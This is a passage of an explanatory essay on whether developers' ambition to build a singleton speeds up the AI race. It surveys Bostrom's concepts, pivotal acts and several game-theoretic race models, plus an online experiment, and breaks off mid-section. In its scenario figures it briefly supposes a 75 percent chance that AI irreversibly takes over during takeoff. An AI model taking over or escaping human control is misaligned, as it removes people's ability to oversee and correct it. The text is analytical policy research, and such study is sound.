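# How much the ambition to build a singleton adds to the AI race

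## Defining singleton ambition and race intensity

The AI race is the competition among companies and governments to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals. In late 2026 the leading developers are American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Chinese developers some months behind. Many people in the field expect the race to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task. Such a system would be worth a lot of money, and every army would want it. Some people have also thought that whoever controlled the first one could end up ruling the world, and have wanted either to hold that position or to keep someone else from holding it. It is hard to tell how much this speeds up the race, because developers would have strong reasons to hurry without it.

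### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

A world under one final authority is usually called a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

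The definition is broad enough to include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom even includes a self-enforcing moral code, if enough people follow it and it leads to coordinated action across the whole world. A singleton could also contain many groups with different goals, as a liberal state does.

For Bostrom, every singleton can solve global coordination problems, and he lists dangerous arms races first among these. So someone who doesn't want power might still want a singleton. Bostrom also gives reasons for caution. When a single state goes bad, its neighbours can overtake or invade it and its people can leave, but a bad singleton would have no neighbours to check it or take in its people. Trying to create a singleton by force while opponents still have significant power could itself be damaging and risky.

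One route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom coined the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the definition and examines it at length. A state with this advantage could decline to use it, in which case no singleton would form. A singleton could also arise by treaty, without anyone having had such a lead.

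The bar for a decisive strategic advantage is very high. Mateusz distinguishes it from being "merely much more powerful", and notes that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq against far weaker opponents. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether an advantage is decisive depends on its holder's situation. A technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and dominating the world may take much more than threatening to destroy it.

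Writers disagree about whether AI could meet that standard. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that it could, because advanced AI would yield new weapons, including cyberattacks able to disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and because past a certain point the leader could keep its lead indefinitely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a very advanced system might overpower rivals who had only today's AI, yet give no decisive advantage over rivals whose systems were slightly behind. For the study of motives, developers' beliefs matter more than which view is correct, because a developer who wrongly expects a decisive advantage may race just as hard as one who is right.

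### Three motives that are easy to confuse

People who talk of "winning" the AI race may want to rule, to end dangerous competition by winning it, or to stop a rival. Asking what would satisfy them helps distinguish these aims from each other and from ordinary commercial or military ones.

The wish to rule, whether for its own sake or to impose values the ruler thinks good, goes beyond the wish to lead a market. The head of a company with nine tenths of the world's AI sales would lead the market, but she would not rule, since governments could still tax her, regulate her or break up her company. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the pull of this kind of control in an April 2026 blog post, quoted in PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*. He traced the drama between AI companies to a "totalizing philosophy" of being the one to control AGI (artificial general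 intelligence, or AI that matches human abilities). He wrote that OpenAI did not want "to have all the power".

A laboratory can want to end the competition without wanting to govern anyone. It might plan to use the first safe superintelligent system to disable every other advanced AI project because it expects one of them to cause a catastrophe. AI safety researchers call this a pivotal act. A treaty that reliably stopped the other projects would fully satisfy such a laboratory, but not a company that wanted to lead the market. A state that wanted only military security would not need to disable other projects as long as it could deter an attack.

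The defensive motive is the wish to build superintelligence first so that a feared rival cannot create a singleton. For example, a government might prefer that nobody build superintelligence, but build it because it expects an enemy to do so. If the enemy verifiably gave up, the government would no longer have this reason to build it, whereas a company seeking customers or a defence ministry seeking better drones would continue anyway.

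Real statements seldom separate these motives cleanly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", a line that Lifland (2026) quotes and disputes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Someone could write this out of fear that an authoritarian state would rule the world, or out of the more ordinary fear of facing a stronger army. In the same sentence, Amodei gives further reasons to continue, namely the great benefits of AI and his belief that it is possible to build it safely.

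Strictly speaking, only the wish to rule and the wish to end the competition are singleton ambition, since the defender wants to prevent a singleton. But a defender may decide that the surest way to block a rival is to gain a decisive strategic advantage first, which looks much the same to the rival as a bid to rule.

### Measuring race intensity

Race intensity is how hard developers push for speed, as seen in what they spend, how they divide their compute (chips and the data centres that hold them), and how much delay and safety work they accept. Outsiders can observe signs of a race even though developers' motives are private. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, argues that investment in compute is "the real variable to watch", because it costs real money and was still growing amid the talk of a pause. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal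 for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) makes the point more sharply, observing that the heads of the leading companies signed a public statement on extinction risk in 2023 and have sped up since.

Spending is the easiest of these to find and to misread. A company's compute bill covers serving customers as well as research. Press reports collected by Epoch AI, a research group, put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for compute to serve customers, and $1 billion for research compute, spread over several years. Nearly a third of the total went to serving customers. The cost of training a released model, by contrast, understates the effort. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax.

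The share of compute that goes to capability research, the work of making models more powerful, comes closer to a measure of intent. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds an economic model on it. Each company divides its compute so that

i + x + s = 1,

where i is the share for customers, x the share for capability research and s the share for safety research. A higher x means a harder push. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a company at full speed sets x at 50 percent and s at 5 percent. It then takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

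Even so, x is a poor measure of a company's speed. Halving it to 25 percent delays arrival only from 18 months to 22.1, because compute keeps growing and a slower company has more of it at each later stage. The share can also fall while research grows, simply because the company gains customers. Outsiders also have to estimate the share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the compute that five top developers use, but cloud providers such as Amazon hold some of the capacity behind those developers' products. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, a developer may be unable to move that capacity to research.

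A company shows restraint most directly by accepting delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. He called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the length of a delay is an incomplete measure of restraint. Other research can continue during the wait, and outsiders may not be able to tell a delay for safety from a late delivery of chips. It can also understate restraint. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

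Safety work is least closely tied to speed, since a company can do more of it and race just as hard. In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent with three companies racing. It would fall to 53.6 percent if every company had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, and to 4.1 percent under a common rule limiting every developer's research share at once. These figures come from a model with assumed inputs, but they suggest that a large safety budget doesn't prove a company has slowed.

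### The marginal question

"Do AI developers want dominance?" and "does the wish for dominance make them faster?" are separate questions. The second is about marginal contribution: the change in race intensity when one motive goes and the others stay. If R stands for race intensity, the marginal contribution of singleton ambition is

R(all motives) − R(all motives except singleton ambition).

The marginal contribution of singleton ambition can be zero even when the ambition is strong. Suppose a company will build a data centre if it expects to gain at least $10 billion from it. Customers will bring in $12 billion. The founder also wants dominance, and values the extra chance of achieving it at $15 billion. Either motive alone is enough for the company to build, so each has a marginal contribution of zero, but with neither the company would not build. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined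 because it has several causes, each sufficient on its own.

If customers are instead worth $7 billion and the dream $5 billion, the company builds the data centre only because it has both motives. Each motive's marginal contribution is then the whole data centre. Marginal contributions can add up to more than the whole, as they do here, or to less.

Gan's model shows, for two causes other than singleton ambition, that the share of a race attributed to one cause can depend on the order in which the causes are removed. In the model, companies race faster than they would under a common rule because they compete for a commercial prize and because each ignores the danger its speed imposes on others, called the hazard externality. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule. Averaged over both orders,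 the contest explains 65 percent of the gap, which implies that it explains less than 40 percent when removed second. The order matters because the two causes magnify each other. With three companies, each counts only a third of the danger it adds, so it acts as though every gain from speed were three times as large.

For someone deciding whether to give up the aim of building a singleton, the relevant order is to remove that aim first, with the market and the military rivalry unchanged.

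A motive can be sincere without affecting how fast a company moves. Cowen, drawing on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose, describes Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk as each believing that the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. He thinks we should believe them when they say their motives are altruistic, even though selfish motives would lead them to act the same way. Suppose he is right, and one of them would race for this reason even if he earned nothing from it. Losing that motive would not change his company's pace if investors and customers would push it to the same speed anyway, or if it already buys every chip it can get. It might still affect other things, such as how much the company publishes or which treaties it would support.

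### Four answers

One common view is that commercial pressure explains the race without any ambition to build a singleton. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, which they could justify only with better and better models. She cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over five years, and notes that customers can switch to cheaper models. The writer Cory Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, argues more cynically that the companies fear competition and that talk of superintelligence offers them a way out of it. These pressures plainly favour speed, but it is harder to show that they account for all of the present speed, and some investors may themselves be paying for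 a chance of dominance.

Other writers think that ambition multiplies the existing pressures to race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the mere possibility of a takeover by whoever reaches superintelligence first could set off a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety frighten another into matching them. In their view, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American bid for dominance could help create the rival it is meant to beat. Companies may react similarly. The AI researcher Andrew Critch warns in his essay *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that a laboratory planning to destroy everyone else's chips would make other laboratories more desperate to "get there first". Race models can represent this effect as a larger prize or as greater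 enmity between competitors. The argument depends on rivals taking the ambition seriously and being able to speed up.

Ambition may have mattered mainly at the start. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, recalls that Bostrom's 2014 book briefly alarmed Musk, who then turned to building AGI himself and controlling as much of it as he could. The best-known evidence of this is the emails of OpenAI's founders. If fear of someone else's dominance brought new companies into the field, the race may have started sooner or with more competitors, and revenue may have sustained it since. If so, ambition added a lot to the race in 2015 but may add little today.

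The last answer is that nobody can separate the wish for dominance from commercial and national aims. Cowen comes close to it when he describes company heads as wanting to win in the market and then to have an immense ability to achieve their ends before others do. Mateusz observes that for years people spoke of an "AI race" without making clear whether they meant world domination or just another economic competition. If one system would win customers, strengthen the army and put its owner beyond challenge, no one can remove one of these prizes and leave the rest. Still, the motives would lead to different choices in some cases. If every company were offered a binding rule that protected its profits but kept anyone from pulling far ahead, a company that wanted revenue would have reason to sign. So would one that only feared its rivals, provided it trusted the enforcement, but a company that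 wanted to rule would have to refuse or cheat.

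## Choosing a model of the race

We can't observe the AI race both with and without the ambition to build a singleton, but we can use a mathematical model to estimate how much that ambition adds. In a race model, developers choose how fast to go, knowing what they stand to win and lose. If we remove one motive and solve the model again, the difference in speed is that motive's marginal contribution. The model must therefore represent the ambition to build a singleton separately from other motives.

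A suitable model therefore needs a drawback to speed as well as a prize. The drawback is usually a chance of disaster, and without it everyone would go as fast as possible. The model also needs contest sensitivity (how strongly the chance of winning depends on arriving early), because even an enormous prize is no reason to hurry if hurrying doesn't help to win it. It should separate the prize from ordinary revenue, which a developer earns along the way whether or not it finishes first. Ideally, it would also divide the prize into money and power. The best-known model of the AI race has only some of these features.

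### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins, so every bit of safety costs the same amount of speed. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team's payoff is then

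- 1 if its own AI succeeds,
- 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds,
- 0 if there is a disaster.

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have µ = 0.5, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 68 percent. At an enmity of 1, its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.68 × 0.9, or about 0.61. Both teams therefore have a reason to cut safety, and they keep undercutting each other until neither can gain by changing its choice alone (a Nash equilibrium). At that point safety is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75 percent. Each team's expected payoff is 0.125, a quarter of what it would be if both had chosen complete safety.

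At an enmity of 0.25, cutting safety to 0.9 raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount, but the team now gets 0.75 if its rival wins safely, so the cut would lower its payoff from 0.875 to about 0.85. Both teams therefore stay completely safe, and the risk of disaster is zero.

The general rule comes from weighing a tiny cut in safety, ε. It raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds danger, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

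s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if µ is at least en. Enmity and the number of teams enter only as a product, so four teams at an enmity of 0.5 take the same risks as two at an enmity of 1. Five teams at an enmity of 1 would face a 90 percent risk.

The result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues concerns information. In their model the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. For two teams with µ = 0.5, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

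| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak will probably lose if it plays safe, so it takes more risks. When both teams can see that they are close, the leader cuts safety to stay ahead. Real developers can compare each other's released models but not their unreleased ones, so they fall somewhere between the last two columns. In that range, halving enmity from 1 lowers the risk by 6 to 17 percentage points, compared with 25 when neither team knows how capable either one is. The estimated effect of enmity therefore depends on what developers know about each other.

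The model doesn't represent time, and each team chooses only once. It can rank situations by danger, but it can't predict how many months a delay will last or how many billions will be spent.

### What enmity leaves out

Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, whatever the reason. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adapts the model to study a promise by developers to donate much of any enormous profits. In that paper, an enmity of 0.4 means a team thinks a rival's victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The paper suggests that enmity might be low because being first brings little advantage, or because a disaster would threaten a wider economy that the team cares about. It treats the prize as profits, but notes that it could also be market share or economic power. A company afraid of losing its customers, a patriot who can't bear to see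 another country win and a founder who dreads living under a rival's singleton could all have an enmity of 0.5, in which case they would all cut safety by the same amount.

Enmity can be calculated from the teams' motives. Let W be the value of winning and L the value of a rival's win, with disaster at zero. Enmity is then (W − L)/W. Suppose two laboratories each value winning at 10, for the revenue, and a rival's win at 6, because they could still do business in a richer world. Their enmity is 0.4. If both founders also want to rule and value that at another 10, W rises to 20 and enmity to 0.7. If neither wants to rule but each fears that the other would, L might fall to zero, which makes enmity 1. For two teams with µ = 0.5 and no knowledge of capabilities, the risk of disaster is 38 percent if they care only about revenue, 64 percent if both also want to rule, and 75 percent if each instead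 fears the other's rule.

These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic shows how singleton ambition and the defensive motive could each speed up a race. It also shows that raising the stakes alone doesn't speed it up. Multiplying both W and L by ten leaves enmity unchanged, because a disaster would also destroy ten times as much.

As with the data centre, how much one motive adds to the risk depends on how strong the others are. Suppose the fear of domination adds 0.25 to enmity. Removing it lowers the risk in the example from 75 to 67 percent if total enmity is 1, but from 50 percent to zero if total enmity is 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside enmities above 1, which would describe a team that prefers disaster to a rival's triumph. Someone who thinks a permanent tyranny is worse than extinction would have this preference, and the model would understate how much risk he would accept.

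*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to separating the motives. In its model, a race takes W rounds (W is now a length of time). Developers compete in every round for a benefit b, which can stand for ordinary revenue, and whoever finishes first wins a prize B for reaching "AI supremacy". Skipping precautions makes a developer faster but puts everything it has earned at risk. The model uses a method from evolutionary game theory, in which developers copy whichever strategy has been earning the most instead of calculating which is best.

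The outcome depends on how B/W, the prize divided by the number of rounds in the race, compares with b, the revenue per round. In one example, B is 10,000 and b is 4. If supremacy is 100 rounds away, the prize is worth 100 a round and outweighs revenue. In that race, if unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, unsafe work spreads unless the risk of a setback exceeds about 78 percent. Yet everyone would be better off working safely at any risk above 33 percent. If supremacy is a million rounds away, revenue matters more than the prize and safe developers do better.

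Neither of those percentages depends on B. If the prize in the short race were halved, it would still be worth 50 a round, against 4 from everyday revenue, so developers would behave as before. Taking dominance out of the prize would slow them only if the remaining money were small enough to be comparable with everyday revenue. Han and colleagues use "supremacy" to mean being first in some domain of AI, which could be a market, and nothing in the mathematics requires B to be political.

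Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race for the commercial prize even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. So if a company head says the race is probably a mistake but keeps racing, that alone is not evidence of a hidden wish for power.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

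Real developers watch each other and adjust their plans in response. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or in the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than racing. Both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end all their profits, but only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

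A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. The firms can either race forever or pace. If they are tied at the threshold, pacing means advancing together no faster than safety does. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that measures how dangerous it would be to race from the threshold onwards.

| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
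|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; the firms cannot keep pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. The upper cutoff is the growth a leader gives up by slowing down alone.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between them. When the firms start level, each firm's future is worth 0.400 relative to current profit if both pace forever and 0.345 if both race, so both prefer pacing. But a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing and then has to start racing again, so it will race if it expects its rival to race.

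Multiplying every profit by ten would not change these results, again because disaster would cost ten times as much. The results depend on how steeply profit varies with capability. For simplicity, this example holds the hazard constant above the threshold. If the hope of dominance makes both firms care more about the gap between them, it might raise α from 2 to 3 and β from 1 to 2. The lower cutoff stays at 0.5 and the upper one rises to 1.5. At a hazard of 1.2, where pacing but not racing was an equilibrium, racing becomes one too. If ambition instead makes each firm value its own capability more, raising α alone to 3, the cutoffs become 1 and 1.5. Then at a hazard of 0.9, pacing is no longer an equilibrium.

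At hazards below 0.5 or above 1.5, neither change makes a difference. Ambition matters when the hazard is near a cutoff. Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, so a firm could give up its own ambition and still race because it expects the other to. The numbers in this example are illustrative and aren't meant to describe today's industry.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms reveal their models only on release, one firm can race unseen until then. If safety advances at half of full speed, six months of hidden racing would give that firm a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Between the cutoffs, pacing can then last only if the delay before release is short enough.

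The model would mislead someone who used it to study a decisive strategic advantage, because profit rises smoothly with capability and no level of capability ends the race. A firm that breaks away therefore always faces a rival that races in response. A firm that could put itself beyond challenge before the rival reacted would not have to worry about that response. If a singleton is within reach, restraint is probably more fragile than it is in the model. On the other hand, the model's firms count a disaster only as lost profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

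### When rivals cannot see each other stop

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is hard. In their model, two firms advance at a constant speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. The danger comes only from advancing the technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped. Both then keep earning from what they have already built.

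If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past a ceiling, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. The floor is the point where a monopolist would stop.

One of the paper's examples separates the effect of rivalry from that of profitability alone. The firms' profits grow with their own technology, and a contest weight, γ, sets how strongly each firm's share depends on being ahead. With illustrative numbers, the technology stops at a level of 1.0 when there is no contest (γ = 0) and somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5 when γ = 1. Rivalry then accounts for roughly half to 70 percent of the final level. This is close to the calculation needed to answer the marginal question, except that γ would cover an ordinary fight for market share as well as a fight for dominance.

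When news of a stop arrives late, a firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is certain, though there are still equilibria in which both firms stop. In the main example, the delay would have to exceed 15 years, assuming the 10 percent discount rate is yearly. The threshold is this long because a single year of racing carries a 63 percent chance of disaster in that example.

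Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be what economists call a crazy type, one that never stops. Applied to the same example with an average delay of two years, the formulas in *Racing to Ruin* imply that every equilibrium is a race to disaster if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 percent. Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop at once or may race forever. Above that, stopping becomes likely. At 50 percent, the chance that two rational firms both fail to stop is at most 4 percent. Firms need more trust when the technology is less dangerous. If the hazard is 40 percent lower, every equilibrium is a race to disaster until trust reaches about 38 percent.

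Faster news can backfire when trust is low, because each firm then has a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

A founder who would accept any danger for a chance to rule the world is a natural candidate for the crazy type. If rivals believe he is one, they may race even if they have no such ambition themselves, so even an undeserved reputation for wanting a singleton could speed up the race. But a firm might also refuse to stop because its head doesn't believe in the danger or because its lenders won't allow a pause. And an ambitious founder who takes the danger seriously would stop, because he couldn't rule the world if humanity went extinct. Distrust between developers is therefore not always fear of domination.

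The results also rely on the danger ending when the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that if AI systems already in use remain dangerous, higher risk can prolong the race, because firms that may be doomed anyway have less to gain by stopping.

### An experiment with a two-player race

All these models rest on assumptions about how people respond to a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by having pairs of online volunteers race each other in the role of technology companies.

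In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Each round after the fifth had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them. But a winner who had played unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe moves, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

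The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 players in 172 pairs made from the second round on. Players chose the unsafe option 58 percent of the time overall. They chose it 64 percent of the time in the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 percent and 90 percent groups.

Before the game, each player picked one of six gambles, from a sure payment to a very risky bet, as a measure of their taste for risk. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that this taste would affect unsafe play, and that players would be safer at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then explored what else might explain the players' choices.

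In the main analysis, the rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. For a player who had just played safe and was in about an average position, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 80 percent (p = 0.002). Position in the race mattered less, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, those further ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

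So falling behind did predict unsafe speed better than a taste for risk, which was never a significant predictor, but the evidence for an effect of falling behind is weak. The effect of the rival's last move is also less certain than it looks. It was less than half as large, and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), in a second analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Some of the apparent copying may come from reckless pairs in which both players would have played unsafe anyway.

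Laggards don't always gamble in theoretical models either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models two competing states and finds that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind avoids a risky technology until it has caught up.

Most of the players' choices in the experiment were unsafe, even though they could win only a couple of pounds and losing put nobody under anyone's rule. This suggests that a developer who speeds up because a rival has done so need not want a singleton or fear one. However, the instructions described the two companies to every player as competing for "technological supremacy", and those words may have made people more combative. Fernández Domingos and Han never varied the wording, the size of the prize or the presence of a rival, so their results can't show how much any of these contributed. A better test of motives would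 offer the same money under different descriptions, or let the winner decide what the loser earns in a later game.

The game also differed from an AI race in that a reckless winner could ruin only himself. An AI catastrophe would ruin the winner's rivals and everyone else too, so the experiment doesn't measure the hazard externality.

Gan's model is better suited to quantifying the effect of ambition because it divides the racing hurdle into separate parts for impatience, the hazard externality and the contest over the prize. The racing hurdle is the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a racing developer accepts the delay.

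## Estimating the share of the prize that is dominance

Gan models three identical labs during a takeoff period, from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. A lab that gets through sooner is more likely to win a prize, but its speed also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. Gan treats the whole prize as commercial, but the formulas would also work if part of it were the chance to rule. We can therefore suppose that some fraction of the prize is dominance, remove it, and calculate how much the labs would slow down.

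### The takeoff period

The length of takeoff, the level of danger and the number of labs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a list of policy proposals from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It describes three leading companies that could complete takeoff in a year and a half at full speed, with a 75 percent chance that AI would irreversibly take over. If the government capped the risk each company could take, that chance might fall to about 40 percent. The group offers these numbers only "for the sake of example". Gan assumes most of the other inputs, including the growth of compute and the size of the prize.

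Progress accelerates during takeoff because compute doubles every six months and better AI does research faster. At full speed, with half its compute in capability research, a lab covers the first half of the distance in about 15 months and the second half, when three quarters of the danger arises, in only 3.

Slowing down gives safety research more time, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent. But a slower lab also spends more months running systems that may already be dangerous, so delay doesn't always help. To measure the net benefit, Gan adds up the danger over the whole takeoff period into a single number, the cumulative hazard H. The probability of catastrophe is then

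P = 1 − e^(−H),

and a probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of about 1.39. When all three labs are at full speed, one more month of delay would lower H by about 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent. A month is worth less when the labs are already going slowly. If they put only 8 percent of their compute into research, another month lowers H by 4.5 percent.

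### The contest and the hurdle

If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth B, and one lab also wins the prize, Π. In Gan's main case Π is three times B. With N labs, the prize's share of everything at stake is

π = Π/(Π + NB),

which comes to one half with three labs.

The winner emerges from what economists call a logit contest. If lab n finishes takeoff after T_n months, its chance of winning is

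p_n = e^(−κT_n) / (e^(−κT_1) + … + e^(−κT_N)).

Here κ is the contest sensitivity. At κ = 0, speed has no effect on who wins the prize, and at a very high κ, the first lab to finish almost always wins. Gan uses a κ of 0.075 per month, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals would win 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

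Suppose the three labs are level and one considers waiting another month. It expects to end up with 2B, made up of its own business, worth B, and a one-in-three chance of winning 3B. Waiting would lower its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which would reduce its expected value by 0.05B, or 2.5 percent. Getting everything a month later would reduce it by another 0.25 percent, because Gan assumes that labs discount the future by 3 percent a year. The total loss from waiting is 2.75 percent.

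The lab will accept that cost only if waiting makes it safer by at least as much. Each lab causes a third of the total danger, so a lab that waits alone gets only a third of the safety it would get if all three waited. A month of delay would therefore have to be worth three times 2.75 percent before waiting alone paid. In general the racing hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate. With Gan's numbers this is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Impatience contributes 0.25 of this, the hazard externality 0.5 and the contest 7.5.

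The labs speed up until a month of delay is worth as much as the hurdle, which happens when they put 50 percent of their compute into research. Gan picked κ to produce that result, so the match is not evidence that the model is right. The size of the gap that κ has to fill is informative. Impatience and the hazard externality together give a hurdle of only 0.75 percent, which is too low to explain why anyone would go so fast if the danger is as great as the scenario assumes.

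| | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, no contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Under the common rule, all labs have the same research share, set to maximise their combined earnings. One of them will win the prize at any speed, so the group gains nothing by hurrying. The labs would therefore almost stop doing research, which is hard to imagine in practice. If the rule could delay takeoff by at most 12 months, because an outside rival might otherwise catch up, the best research share would be 7.7 percent. Takeoff would last 30 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

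### The number of labs and the order of removal

Going from two labs to three shortens takeoff by almost ten months. Each lab then causes a smaller part of the danger, so it gains less safety by waiting, and it has one more rival to take the prize from. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms move faster when there are more of them, in a model where firms split limited resources between speed and safety. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes", co-author Wioletta Dziuda said in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

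The result depends on how danger grows with the number of labs. In Gan's main version, the total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the hurdle peaks at three labs and falls to about 8.0 percent with four, though the total risk keeps rising up to five labs. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that two competitors are the most dangerous number, as long as nobody values winning more than avoiding catastrophe. This is because taking a small extra risk is less likely to beat many rivals than one, while a catastrophe is just as bad for whoever takes the risk. Polborn also co-wrote the model in which more firms go faster, so the disagreement comes from different assumptions, not from rival groups of researchers.

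The hurdle shows in numbers why the contest's share of the blame depends on the order of removal. Three times 0.25 plus 2.5 is the same 8.25 as before, written so that the hazard externality appears as the factor of three and the contest as the 2.5:

3 × (0.25 + 2.5) = 8.25.

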